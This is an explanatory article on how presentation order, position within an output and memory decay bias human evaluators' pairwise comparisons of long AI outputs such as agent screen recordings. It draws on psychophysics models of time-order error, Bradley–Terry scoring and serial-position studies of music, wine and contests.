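# Order and memory biases when people compare long AI outputs

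## What can order and memory change when a person compares two long outputs?

Order and memory biases are systematic errors that occur when a person's judgment of two things depends on when they encountered each thing, or each part of it, and how much they remember. These biases matter for AI because developers often ask people, called evaluators, which of two outputs from a model is better, a task known as pairwise comparison. Evaluators can reread two short answers shown on one screen. But a video, a spoken reply, a long conversation or an agent trajectory (the record of an AI agent's steps on a task and their results) takes time to get through, so evaluators judge these sequential outputs largely from memory.

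Suppose two 20-minute screen recordings each show an AI agent attempting the same job, such as building a travel budget from a folder of receipts. An evaluator watches recording A, then recording B, and picks the better one. People already make similar judgments. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where two anonymous agents carry out a user's task on identical virtual computers. The user watches synchronised replays of both runs and votes for one of them or for a tie.

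Leaderboards and benchmarks use such verdicts to rank models. The leaderboard of 12 agents on that platform is based on 2,201 votes, and for *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts spent over an hour on the average comparison. Developers also use the verdicts to train reward models, which learn to predict what people prefer and then guide the training of other models. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a reward model trained on 20,160 human preference pairs. Not all rankings rely on votes, however. Arena uses pairwise votes for its earlier leaderboards but ranks agents from signals within single sessions, such as whether the user marks a task as a success.

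### From watching to verdict

To judge the two recordings well, the evaluator has to pay attention to all of A, remember it, pay attention to all of B, compare the two and report the result.

An evaluator's attention can fail before their memory does. A twenty-minute recording of an agent clicking through menus is dull, and the event that matters, such as the agent overwriting a file or copying a total from the wrong month, may last four seconds. An evaluator who looks away at that moment will judge the recording without knowing about the error. Study designers can at least make sure that evaluators are shown all of the material. Gupta, Arora and Tankala (2026), in *Timeline-Bench*, a benchmark for video-editing agents, let professional editors answer only after both videos had played to the end at normal speed, and hid the seek bar during the first viewing. In *GAMEGO* (2026), reviewers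 play each AI-built game through to its end before they choose. Kovuru and Jannu (2026), in *CoArena*, a design for a public contest between computer-use agents, discard any vote that arrives in less time than it takes to read the two results. These rules guarantee that evaluators are exposed to the material, but not that they pay attention to it. The *Timeline-Bench* tasks also called for videos of only 25 to 315 seconds.

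Memory can also affect the comparison. When the evaluator answers, the last minute of A is 20 minutes old and its first minute is 40 minutes old. The evaluator may remember little more than "did fine, got confused by the spreadsheet". This loss of detail over time is called memory decay. A memory may also shift. Researchers who ask people to compare two brief vibrations on the skin sometimes describe the memory of the first as drifting towards the average of all the vibrations in the experiment. *The influence of prior experience and expected timing on vibrotactile discrimination* also uses the word "drift", but cautions that there is no direct evidence that the memory trace moves. It is even more speculative to suppose that an impression of an agent's competence drifts in the same way over 20 minutes.

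By the time the evaluator reaches B, they are more tired and already know the task, including which receipts are hard to read and how agent A coped with them. If A misread a date, they may watch for that error in B and give B credit for avoiding it. A could not get similar credit for avoiding B's errors, because the evaluator had not yet seen them.

The evaluator also has to judge different kinds of fault on a single scale, such as A's wrong total and B's long but harmless detour, and has to recall one while the other is still fresh. Using a memory in a comparison can itself distort the memory, according to *Working Memory Content Is Distorted by Its Use in Perceptual Comparisons*, though the tasks there involved colours and shapes that people held in mind for seconds.

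Finally, the answer itself can be biased. An evaluator who cannot tell the two outputs apart but must choose will guess, and guesses can lean towards one side or one slot. Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020), in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, regard this "indecision bias" as the most likely kind of judgment bias when people compare two stimuli. A tie option relieves some of the pressure to guess. Gupta and colleagues let their editors report no meaningful preference, and Kovuru and Jannu's design also lets a judge call both results unacceptable or abstain.

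### Two kinds of order

"Order" can mean two things here. Presentation order is which of the two outputs the evaluator sees first. Within-output position is whether an event comes early, in the middle or late in a single output.

Suppose an evaluator watches 20-minute recordings of two agents. Agent A makes its only mistake at minute 3, and agent B makes an equally bad one at minute 18. If the evaluator watches A first and gives a verdict as soon as B ends, A's mistake is 37 minutes old and B's is 2 minutes old. If B plays first, B's mistake is 22 minutes old and A's is 17, so the order changes which mistake is more recent. Averaged over the two orders, A's mistake is 27 minutes old and B's is 12. Swapping the recordings cannot remove this 15-minute gap, because it comes from when the mistakes occur within the recordings.

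The standard remedy for presentation order is counterbalancing, in which researchers show each pair equally often in both orders so that any advantage of going first or second falls equally on both sides. As the arithmetic shows, this may not help an agent whose one mistake came late in its recording. Conversely, an evaluator with a written list of every error in each recording, with early and late errors printed the same way, would be less affected by where each error occurred but would still read one list before the other.

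Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, treat order and memory as separate problems. They placed short videos of agent behaviour side by side to deal with presentation order. Memory is also subject to the peak-end rule, by which people judge a remembered experience largely by its most intense moment and its last. To reduce this effect, Bewley and Lecue let the videos loop without a time limit, but they expected this to help only partly.

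"Recency" can refer to the order of two outputs or to position within one output. In memory research, primacy and recency mean that people remember the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones. Applied to one long recording, recency would mean extra weight for its late part. But *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares people's ratings of text and audio replies, uses "recency bias" for an effect of which reply came second. *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) also uses the term for students who favour the last projects they saw. A finding of "recency" is therefore hard to use until one knows which meaning is intended. Giving an output extra weight also doesn't always favour it, since extra weight on a poor second recording will count against it.

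An older and more exact term for the effect of presentation order is time-order error, a systematic difference in how people judge two equal stimuli because one came before the other. *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions* recounts that Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, observed in 1860 that the order in which people lift two weights affects how they compare them. Hellström and colleagues call the error positive when people overestimate the first stimulus relative to the second, and negative in the opposite case. The term comes from research on simple magnitudes such as heaviness, loudness and duration, so applying it to the quality of a 20-minute recording extends it by analogy.

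| Bias | What shifts | What may cause it | Example with two 20-minute recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-order error | Which of two equal outputs seems better | The evaluator compares something present with something remembered | Two identical runs, yet the second seems more competent |
| Primacy effect, first output | The first output counts for more | The first output sets the standard for the second | A fast first agent makes a normal second one look slow |
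| Recency effect, second output | The second output counts for more | Its details are fresher | The evaluator can list B's errors but not A's |
| Primacy effect, early part of an output | The opening counts for more | An early impression colours what follows | A clumsy start makes later pauses look like confusion |
| Recency effect, late part of an output | The ending counts for more | The ending is the freshest part of that output | One fumble at minute 18 outweighs one at minute 3 |
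| Memory decay | How much detail the verdict rests on | Time passes between viewing and answering | After a lunch break only a general impression of A is left |

### Why side-by-side display does not settle the matter

An obvious way to avoid biases from temporal ordering is to show both recordings at once. Bewley and Lecue reasoned that these biases should not be in effect with their videos side by side. That is plausible for short looping clips. It is even more plausible for simpler material, such as pairs of lines on a screen, because a person can see at a glance whether two lines have the same length. In a task with such pairs, *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* identifies the use of working memory as the critical difference between successive and simultaneous comparison.

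An evaluator watching two 20-minute recordings side by side can look at only one screen at a time, while both screens change and carry text. According to *Multiple event monitoring*, people can monitor only about two to three items at once for an event, and a single desktop can hold more than that. An evaluator who follows the left agent through minute 7 misses much of minute 7 on the right. They can rewind, but then they are again watching the recordings one after the other, in an order they chose and the researchers may not have recorded.

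Even without rewinding, the evaluator has to remember what they saw on one side while looking at the other. *AnimationDiff* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing computer animations, points out that side-by-side placement relies on the viewer's memory to connect the two objects. This also applies to still images. Fingerprint examiners comparing two prints side by side keep returning to the left one, and *Gaze behavior and cognitive states during fingerprint target group localization* suggests that their short-term memory of it is fading or that they are reluctant to trust it.

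Synchronised replay adds a difficulty specific to agents, because two agents may be at different stages of the work at the same minute. At minute 7, one may be adding up totals while the other is still opening receipts, so the moments the evaluator should compare never appear together. Switching between full-size views also has drawbacks. *To Slide or Not to Slide* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 360-degree video, argues that switching burdens short-term visual memory, especially when the videos are long, while a side-by-side layout splits the field of view and breaks up the scene.

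Side-by-side display probably helps. It can replace one 20-minute gap between looking at A and looking at B with many gaps of a few seconds, and it lets the evaluator check the outputs instead of relying on memory. But a late mistake is still fresher in the evaluator's mind than an early one.

The effect of screen position can also be hard to separate from the effect of viewing order. *LH-Bench* (2026), in which people compare interfaces built by agents, randomises which output appears on the left for each vote to reduce ordering effects. This also randomises which output evaluators see first if they nearly always start on the left. If their habits vary, the output on the left won't always be the one they see first, and researchers would need a log of what each person opened or played first to tell whether side or viewing order affected the vote.

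### How verdicts become scores

To turn many verdicts into a ranking, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess and to its independent rediscovery by Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each competitor has a quality score *q*, and the log-odds that people prefer A to B equal the difference between the two scores:

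ln [ P(A preferred) / P(B preferred) ] = *q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub>

If A has a score of 1.2 and B has a score of 0.8, the difference is 0.4 and the odds that A wins are e<sup>0.4</sup>, or about 1.49 to 1. A should therefore win about 60 comparisons in 100. Scores of 5.2 and 4.8 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts.

Gaps between real competitors can be smaller than this. In *Computer Agent Arena*, the two highest-rated agents, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were 27 points apart on the Elo scale used in chess. A 400-point gap on that scale means odds of ten to one, so a 27-point gap means the leader should win about 54% of their meetings. If one agent's recording were always shown second, a bias towards the second recording could produce the same margin by changing four votes in a hundred.

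The right-hand side of the formula has no term for order. Suppose evaluators prefer A in 65% of comparisons when it comes second and in 55% when it comes first. If half of them get each order, A wins 60% overall and the estimated gap is about 0.4. If A always comes second, it wins 65% and the estimate rises to 0.62, even though the recordings are the same. Researchers who know the order can add an order term for the advantage of being first or second.

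Like what Hellström and colleagues call the simple difference model of comparison, the formula rests on the assumption that a judgment depends only on the difference between two stimuli as the person experiences each of them. Under that assumption, two equal recordings should split the votes evenly in either order, and there should be no time-order error.

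## Why can the same thing seem better or worse when it comes second?

When people compare two things one after the other, the order can bias their judgment, as Fechner found with lifted weights in 1860. He called this bias the *Zeitfehler*, German for "time error". Researchers have since found it in hearing, vision and taste, according to *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions*. Fechner also introduced the experimental study of aesthetics in 1876. Hellström notes in *Time-Order Effects for Aesthetic Preference* that Fechner apparently never asked whether order affects which of two things people like better.

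### Why subtraction is not enough

The simple difference model, in which people subtract one sensation from the other, dates to papers the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. Sensations are noisy, so the same weight feels a little heavier on one lift than on the next. But noise that is equally likely to make each lift feel heavier cannot produce a time-order error either.

Hellström reports that in older experiments with gaps of several seconds, people generally judged the second of two equal stimuli to be greater, and this tendency grew with the strength of the stimuli. With weak stimuli, they judged the first to be greater. Adding a constant to the subtraction to represent a general advantage of coming first or second cannot explain this pattern, because the resulting error would have the same size and direction for light and heavy weights.

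### Blending each stimulus with an average

Hellström's own explanation, the sensation-weighting model, came out of an experiment on loudness that he published in 1979. As Hellström and colleagues recount, he used 16 combinations of tone length and gap, with 12 different listeners for each, and 16 pairs of loudness levels within each combination. How much each tone counted towards the answer varied with the timing. Once Hellström knew these two weights, he could also predict most of the constant that was left over in his equation. He took this to mean that listeners compare two blends, each made of one tone and an average level, instead of comparing the tones directly. In symbols:

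*d* = *k* { [*s*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *s*<sub>1</sub>)*r*<sub>1</sub>] − [*s*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *s*<sub>2</sub>)*r*<sub>2</sub>] }

- *d* is the difference that the person experiences. If it is positive, the first stimulus seems greater (or better, when the question is about preference). If it is negative, the second does.
- *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the sensations that the first and second stimulus produce.
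- *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the reference levels, the internal averages that the person blends with each sensation.
- *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the weights on the stimuli. A weight of 1 means that the person uses the stimulus alone, and a weight of 0 means that only the reference level counts.
- *k* is a constant that converts the result into the units of the answer scale.

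Later versions of the model add a term *b* for any bias in the answer itself. The reference level is usually near the middle of the stimuli in the experiment, often slightly below it. In the loudness experiment, the tones averaged 69.75 decibels, and Hellström estimated reference levels of 67.4 for the first tone and 68.2 for the second.

Blending a remembered value with the average is a sensible way to use a poor memory. Suppose the stimuli in a series average 50 and someone remembers the last one as 90. Values that high are rare in the series and memory is imprecise, so the true value was probably lower than 90. In textbook statistics, the best weight on the remembered value is the variance of the stimuli divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the memory error. If the stimuli have a variance of 300 and the memory error has a variance of 200, the weight should be 300/500,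 or 0.6. For a fresher memory with an error variance of 75, it should be 300/375, or 0.8. Hellström similarly argues that the average fills in for information that is missing or noisy, for instance because of memory loss, and that this helps people tell stimuli apart. The time-order error is a side effect that appears when the two stimuli get different weights.

With these weights (0.6 for the first stimulus and 0.8 for the second), a reference level of 50 for both and *k* = 1, the model gives the following results for pairs of equal stimuli.

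| Value of both stimuli | First, after blending | Second, after blending | *d* | Which seems better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62 | 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66 | −4 | The second |
| 50 | 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 50 = 50 | 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 50 = 50 | 0 | Neither |
| 30 | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 38 | 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 34 | +4 | The first |

The first stimulus always ends up closer to 50, which makes it seem worse if it was good and better if it was poor. When both reference levels are equal, the formula for two equal stimuli simplifies to *d* = *k*(*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>)(*x* − *r*), so the error grows with the gap between the weights and with the stimuli's distance from the reference level.

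The effect can also make the worse stimulus seem better. If the first stimulus is worth 75 and the second 70, their blended values are 65 and 66, so the second seems better. Among poor stimuli, if the first is worth 25 and the second 30, their blended values are 35 and 34, so the first seems better.

If evaluators judge long AI outputs in the same way, they will favour the second of two good recordings and the first of two poor ones. "Good" here means better than the evaluator's reference level, so which recording in a pair is favoured can depend on the evaluator. If both recordings are worth 70, an evaluator with a reference level of 50 will favour the second. If another evaluator has spent the week watching excellent agents and has a reference level of 80, *d* becomes +2 and that evaluator will favour the first.

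### Moving the reference level

Hellström and colleagues tested this part of the model with time intervals. Participants saw a light flash twice, then twice again, and reported which pair of flashes had the longer interval between them. On each trial, one interval was a standard of fixed length and the other varied around it. In one experiment, each block of trials had a single standard of 100, 215, 464 or 1,000 milliseconds. In another, with different people, each block mixed two standards, either 100 and 215 milliseconds or 464 and 1,000.

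Mixing should change the average that people blend in. A 100-millisecond standard now appears among longer intervals, so people should remember it as longer than before, and they should remember a 215-millisecond standard as shorter. The average also affects the second interval, but the researchers expected a smaller effect there because the first interval has just updated what people expect.

The error shifted in the direction the researchers had predicted at all four lengths. Compared with the unmixed blocks, people judged the first interval longer relative to the second by 5.2% of the standard at 100 milliseconds and by 6.0% at 464. They judged it shorter by 4.8% at 215 and by 8.7% at 1,000. Three of the four shifts were smaller than the researchers' rough forecasts, perhaps because reference levels resist change within one experiment. Even so, the result is hard to explain without something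 like a reference level, since the standards were the same in both experiments.

### Preferences for music, colours and jingles

Experiments on what people like are closer to an evaluator's task than experiments on heaviness or duration, because the quality of an AI output can't be physically measured the way those can.

Koh (1967) had people rate musical excerpts for pleasantness, then played pairs with equal ratings to other listeners, with a gap of about 6 seconds between the two excerpts. The vocal excerpts lasted a minute each and the piano excerpts 15 seconds. Listeners tended to prefer the second of two equally pleasant excerpts and the first of two equally unpleasant ones, the same reversal as in the table above.

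Hellström points out that Koh did not account for differences between listeners. Two excerpts with the same average rating may be far from equal to a particular listener. Koh also never varied the gap. Hellström therefore ran two experiments that measured each listener's preferences and used several gaps.

In the first experiment, 32 psychology students compared colour patterns, each a rectangle with two colours in a four-part checkerboard. Each pattern appeared for a tenth of a second, with a gap of 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 or 2.7 seconds before the next. Each student compared every pair of the five patterns in both orders and at all four gaps, for a total of 80 comparisons. They pressed a key for the first pattern, the second or "cannot decide". In the second experiment, 30 people did the same with five jingles of seven notes. Each jingle lasted 1.4 seconds, and the gaps ranged from half a second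 to 4 seconds.

To estimate the weights, Hellström valued each pattern or jingle separately for each person, by how often that person chose it across all 80 comparisons. He then calculated how strongly the choices within pairs depended on the first item's value and on the second's. The second item's value mattered more in both experiments, whereas the two would matter equally if people simply subtracted one from the other. If the true weights were equal, differences this large would arise by chance about 2 times in 100 for the patterns and 1 time in 100 for the jingles.

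On average, people also chose the second item slightly more often than the first. But this time-order error did not differ significantly from zero in either experiment (*p* = 0.085 for the patterns and 0.35 for the jingles), so it is weak evidence that coming second generally helps.

These two results are compatible. In the model, the error depends on both the weights and how far the stimuli are from the reference level. An experiment with as many pairs at 30 as at 70 would have an average error of zero, even though order affected every pair. Hellström estimated that the reference level was a little below the average item in both experiments, and suggested that the plain grey screen and the faint rumble of the computer's fan had lowered it. That would explain a small overall lean towards the second item.

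Order effects can favor the second of two good outputs but the first of two poor ones. Across a set of AI comparisons, these effects may cancel out, so checking only whether the second output wins more than half the time could miss them. Checking good and poor pairs separately could reveal both.

Koh observed the reversal directly, but in pairs that were equal only on average. Hellström measured individual preferences and inferred the reversal from the unequal weights. He suspects that the same weighting occurs in any difficult choice between successive options, including the two options in a survey question. Other psychologists explain those cases by how people match the features of one option against the other.

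### Order also affects how small a difference people notice

Order can make one of two equal stimuli seem greater. It can also change how large a difference has to be before people detect it, which psychologists call the standard-position effect or the Type B effect.

Hellström and Rammsayer (2015), in *Time-order errors and standard-position effects in duration discrimination*, measured how well 112 students could tell durations apart. On each trial, participants compared a standard interval with a varying one, with a 900-millisecond gap between them. A computer adjusted the varying interval after every answer until the participant was right about 75% of the time. The remaining difference between the two intervals is the threshold, and a lower threshold means higher sensitivity.

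Half of the students judged intervals marked by a flash at each end. With a standard of one second, they needed a difference of about 18% when the second interval varied and about 23% when the first did, a threshold ratio of 0.763. With a standard of a tenth of a second, the pattern reversed, and they needed about 46% when the second interval varied and 27% when the first did, a ratio of 1.703.

The sensation-weighting model accounts for both patterns. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, making the first stimulus 10 units stronger changes *d* by 6, while the same increase in the second changes it by 8. A change in the first stimulus must therefore be larger for a person to notice it. In the simplest case, the ratio of the thresholds equals *s*<sub>1</sub>/*s*<sub>2</sub>, which is 0.75 here, close to the 0.763 for the one-second intervals. The model produces the reversed pattern for very short intervals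 only if the first stimulus has the greater weight. Hellström and Rammsayer suggest that when two brief stimuli follow each other closely, the first interferes with the second, whereas over longer times the main problem is that people lose part of their memory of the first.

An evaluator who gives less weight to the first recording would be more likely to miss a small improvement in it than in the second. Counterbalancing the order spreads this loss of sensitivity across both agents but does not remove it.

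### A reference that changes with every trial

The internal reference model gives a different explanation of the Type B effect. In it, a person compares the second stimulus with a running average that includes the first. *Internal reference updating in visual duration discrimination* gives the model in two lines:

*D*<sub>n</sub> = *I*<sub>n</sub> − *X*<sub>2,n</sub>

*I*<sub>n</sub> = *g* × *I*<sub>n−1</sub> + (1 − *g*) × *X*<sub>1,n</sub>

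Here *n* is the trial number, *X*<sub>1,n</sub> and *X*<sub>2,n</sub> are the perceived sizes of the two stimuli on that trial, and *I*<sub>n</sub> is the internal reference. *g*, which is at least 0 and less than 1, determines how much of the old reference carries over. If *D*<sub>n</sub> is positive, a person with no bias judges the first stimulus to be greater.

Suppose *g* is 0.4 and the reference is 50. If both stimuli on the next trial are 70, the new reference is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 70 = 62. The second stimulus is compared at its full value of 70, so it seems greater by 8. The reference of 62 carries over to the following trial. If both stimuli on that trial are 30, the reference becomes 0.4 × 62 + 0.6 × 30 = 42.8, and the first seems greater by 12.8. This error would have been smaller if the previous pair had been weaker.

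The model also explains the Type B effect, in which people are usually more sensitive when the standard comes first. According to *Duration Comparisons for Vision and Touch Are Dependent on Presentation Order*, a standard that comes first keeps the internal reference steady by adding the same value to it on every trial. When the varying stimulus comes first, the reference shifts between trials and people become less sensitive. The study found the effect both across vision and touch and within a single sense. *Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement*, a meta-analytic review, lists the internal reference as one of three families of explanation for the effect.

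In the internal reference model, the second stimulus enters the comparison at full weight, so the first can never count for more. People should therefore never be more sensitive to differences when the first stimulus varies than when the second does. In Hellström's model, either stimulus can count for more, because both are already in memory by the time a person compares them.

The results for very short intervals support Hellström's model, but they are not entirely consistent. In their second experiment, Hellström and Rammsayer played bursts of noise to another group. The reversal appeared at 215 and 464 milliseconds but not at 100, where it had appeared for similar noises in the first experiment. They had no explanation for this. When Hellström and colleagues later repeated the experiment, ordinary tests of the noise thresholds showed no clear reversal, and only an analysis that used differences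 between individuals supported it. With flashes and mixed standards, though, people were clearly more sensitive at 100 milliseconds when the first interval varied.

This dispute matters less for long outputs than for theory. The reversals come from stimuli and gaps that last well under a second or not much longer. When stimuli and gaps are longer, both models usually give the second stimulus more influence, and in both, people blend the first stimulus with an average of other things they have experienced. In the internal reference model, that average contains only stimuli from the experiment, while Hellström's reference level can also include the background and earlier experience.

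### Could it just be guessing?

Some researchers think that much of the time-order error has little to do with memory. *A model for the time-order error in contrast discrimination* (Alcalá-Quintana and García-Pérez, 2011) proposes that people compare stimuli by a single process that does not depend on order, and that other factors distort the results. The first stimulus may briefly make the senses less responsive to the second, the gaps between stimuli or trials may be too short, and people may favour one answer over the other.

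The last of these is easiest to see in a forced choice. Suppose someone compares two equal stimuli 100 times. The first feels greater in 20 cases, the second feels greater in 20, and the person cannot tell in the other 60. If they must choose and they guess "second" two times out of three, they will answer "second" 60 times and "first" 40 times. In the Bradley–Terry example earlier, a real quality gap of 0.4 produced the same split. Here the stimuli are equal, and the imbalance comes entirely from how the person guesses.

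*The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) argues that forced choices make it impossible to separate what people perceive from how they guess, and proposes adding a third answer, "can't tell". In the example, this would give 20 answers each way and 60 of "can't tell", with no sign of an order effect. A third answer does not remove every bias, since a person may need less evidence to say "second" than to say "first". In the version of the model in *Does time ever fly or slow down?*, the pattern of answers differs between the two orders only if people have such a bias in how they decide.

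Hellström and others have replied with experiments that vary whether people are asked which stimulus is greater or which is smaller. A person who guesses "second" whenever they are unsure will seem to overestimate the second stimulus when asked which is greater, and to underestimate it when asked which is smaller. A guessing habit should therefore reverse the error when the question changes. Jamieson and Petrusic ran such experiments in 1975 and Hellström did in 1977, and Hellström and colleagues report that the error hardly changed.

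Other results in this section are also hard to explain as guessing. Listeners preferred the second of two pleasant excerpts but the first of two unpleasant ones. A fixed habit of answering "second" would not produce this pattern, and neither would a temporary loss of responsiveness that weakened the second stimulus in every pair. In Hellström's preference experiments, the second item still had more weight even though people could answer "cannot decide".

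Guessing still matters. In their own data on time intervals, Hellström and colleagues estimated a bias towards answering "first interval longer" equal to about 3.5% of the standard's length. This bias varied a lot between people and explained much of the difference between them, but it could not explain why the error changed with the length of the interval. *Duration discrimination* similarly concludes that the evidence points to causes that act before the decision, but that biases in the decision itself cannot be ruled out entirely.

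Evaluators of AI outputs probably have both problems. A tie option helps with the guessing, but it would do little for an evaluator who really does find the second recording better because their memory of the first has drifted towards the average.

### From seconds to minutes

The longest trial in Hellström's jingle experiment took less than 7 seconds from the first note to the last. A pair of Koh's vocal excerpts took just over two minutes. Two 20-minute recordings take 40 minutes, about 350 times as long as the longest jingle trial and 19 times as long as a pair of vocal excerpts.

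We can't simply apply the weights from these experiments to recordings of that length, because the weights changed with timing and material even within a few seconds. In Hellström's loudness experiment, the first tone counted for much more when the tones lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds and the gaps 100 to 700 milliseconds. The second counted for more once both the tones and the gaps lasted at least a second. With jingles, the second gained weight as the gap grew from half a second to 4 seconds, but Hellström found no such trend with colour patterns.

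The effect could be larger or smaller with long outputs. Over 20 minutes, an evaluator forgets far more of the first recording than a listener forgets of a jingle in 4 seconds, which should pull its remembered quality further towards the average. But people can put a judgment of an agent into words, such as "finished the budget but misread two receipts", more easily than they can describe the exact loudness of a tone, and they may remember those words long after they forget the details. To measure the weights for such recordings, researchers would need to show evaluators pairs of equal quality in both orders, at several levels from poor to excellent, much as Koh did with music.

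## When people choose between successive options or performances, does the first or the last gain?

Order can also matter because of how people compare options. In 1989 the psychologists Houston, Sherman and Baker proposed that people usually take one option as the subject and check its features against those of the other, the referent. Shared features cancel out, and the subject's unique features get more attention than the referent's. In 2003 Bruine de Bruin and Keren applied this direction-of-comparison account to options that people judge in sequence, where the newer option is usually the subject.

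Suppose two agents both get the travel budget right. Agent A asked before deleting a duplicate file, and agent B flagged a receipt it could not read. An evaluator who watches B second notices the flag and realises that A didn't raise one. They are less likely to ask whether B checked before deleting anything, so B gets more credit for its good feature than A does for its own. Now suppose that A deleted the file without asking and B ignored the unreadable receipt. The evaluator notices B's fault more than A's, so A benefits.

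The account therefore predicts an advantage for the second of two good options and the first of two bad ones, as sensation weighting does. But it attributes the advantage to the direction of the comparison, which the wording of a question can change. *Asking comparative questions* reports four studies, with 118 students and 617 other adults, of questions such as whether tennis is more or less exciting than soccer. Tennis is the subject of that question and soccer is the referent. Swapping the two could change the answers a lot, and in some cases reversed which option came out ahead. An evaluation form that asks whether the first recording was better or worse than the second might make the first recording the subject, even though the evaluator saw it earlier.

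### The case for a first-option advantage

Other experiments suggest that people favour whatever they meet first. Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, introduced 123 participants to two salesmen, two saleswomen and two teams, showing photos or names for 30 seconds per option. Participants then took a reaction-time test of how readily they linked each option with words like "better" and "worse". They linked the first option more strongly with "better", a moderate effect (*r* = 0.38). Order made no difference to the preferences they stated.

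In a second experiment, 207 people at a Boston train station chose between two similar pieces of bubble gum. Of those told to choose within about a second, 62% took the piece they had seen first, compared with 51% of those told to think about it. A third experiment showed 31 people photos of two convicted criminals. On the reaction-time test, people again favoured the first, this time as the better candidate for parole, but their stated preferences again showed no reliable effect of order.

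The parole result would also fit the direction-of-comparison account, which predicts an advantage for the first of two bad options. The salespeople and gum results are harder to explain that way, because the first of two acceptable options gained. But Carney and Banaji found no advantage for the first option when people stated a preference after some thought, as evaluators of AI outputs usually do.

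A study of wine did find an advantage for the first option in a considered choice. Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues, in *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, gave 142 people two, three, four or five samples of wine. Each person's samples were all the same wine, but they believed the wines were different. They had about 25 seconds for each sample, with 10 seconds between samples, and named their favourite at the end. Of the 32 people who tasted two samples, about 70% preferred the first. The direction of comparison cannot easily explain this, because identical wines have no distinctive features to check.

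With four or five samples, the last one also gained, but only among people who knew a lot about wine. About 30% of them chose it, when an even split would have given 25% for four samples and 20% for five. These percentages are rough because only 19 knowledgeable tasters had four samples and 21 had five.

### How one habit can favour both ends

Mantonakis and colleagues explain both advantages with a single process. The taster keeps a current favourite and compares each new wine with it. Suppose each new wine has a 30% chance of replacing the favourite. Each wine then has the following chance of being the final choice.

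| Wines tasted | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 30% | | | |
| 3 | 49% | 21% | 30% | | |
| 4 | 34% | 15% | 21% | 30% | |
| 5 | 24% | 10% | 15% | 21% | 30% |

To be chosen, the first wine has to win every comparison, whereas the last has to win only one. If tasters are reluctant to switch, the first wine therefore has a clear lead in short series, but in a series of five, the last wine is ahead. Mantonakis and colleagues fit their data more closely by assuming that favourites become harder to displace later in the series.

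Canic and Pachur (2014), in *Serial-position effects in preference construction*, turned this idea into a formula for the chance that a new option replaces the favourite:

*P*(new) = (1 − π) × *Q*<sub>new</sub> / (*Q*<sub>new</sub> + *Q*<sub>old</sub>)

*Q*<sub>new</sub> and *Q*<sub>old</sub> are the qualities of the two options, and π is inertia, the chance that the person keeps the favourite without considering quality. If the qualities are equal and π is 0.4, the new option wins 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time, as in the table. Without inertia, it wins half the time, so the last of four equal options becomes the final favourite in 50% of cases and the first in 12.5%.

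In computer simulations with 2 to 20 successive options, Canic and Pachur found that the first option gained only when there was inertia. Real differences in quality shrank the last option's advantage, because a late option is more likely to be compared with a favourite that is already very good.

A pairwise comparison of AI outputs is a series of only two, so inertia is the only source of an order effect in this model, and it always helps the first output. Suppose the first output has a quality of 4 and the second a quality of 6. Without inertia, the second would win 60% of the time. With inertia (π) at 0.4, it would win 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so evaluators would usually choose the worse output.

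Canic and Pachur suggest that experts have less inertia, which would explain why knowledgeable tasters favoured the last wine in longer series. But with two or three wines, these tasters preferred the first more strongly than novices did. Hiring expert evaluators may therefore not prevent a bias toward the first output in pairwise comparisons.

### Contests in which later performers did better

Contests provide evidence about performances that last minutes and are often judged by experts. To interpret the scores, we need to know how the organisers set the order. Slate (2012) points out that in the second round of figure skating, the leaders from the first round skate last, so late skaters would score higher even if the judges were perfectly fair. When organisers draw the order at random, strong and weak performers are equally likely to get each position, so a difference that persists over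 many contests must come from the position itself.

Even a random draw for performance order cannot show whether position affects the judges or the performers. A pianist who opens a competition may be nervous and play worse. Recordings of AI agents stay the same whichever one an evaluator plays first, so only the effects on judges apply to them.

Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, found that ratings in the Eurovision Song Contest rose with position in the running order. The rise was similar whether jurors scored each song straight after hearing it or gave their final scores after the last song. Ratings also rose with position in the World and European figure skating contests, where judges score each skater straight after the performance.

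This result counts against forgetting as the whole explanation. If jurors gave early songs lower scores because they had partly forgotten them, scoring each song while it was fresh should have removed the effect. Bruine de Bruin proposes that judges form their impressions one act at a time under either procedure. That fits the direction-of-comparison account, since judges can compare each new act with earlier ones and acts at this level have mostly good features. Memory may still matter, because a juror who scores the tenth song against the ninth has to remember the ninth.

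An experiment with pictures also suggests that choices do not simply follow memory. In *Order effects in choice are selectively modulated by cognitive load*, Bhui (2022) showed students series of five abstract images and asked for their favourite. In the first half of the experiment, a distracting task between the images reduced choices of the first image from 25% to 21%. The task also worsened memory of the images, but no more for the first image than for the others.

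Canic and Pachur report that Page and Page (2010) also found a late advantage in the *Idol* television series, where the first and last singers both gained but the last gained more. This is weaker evidence than results from a contest with a random draw, because producers have a reason to put popular acts first or last.
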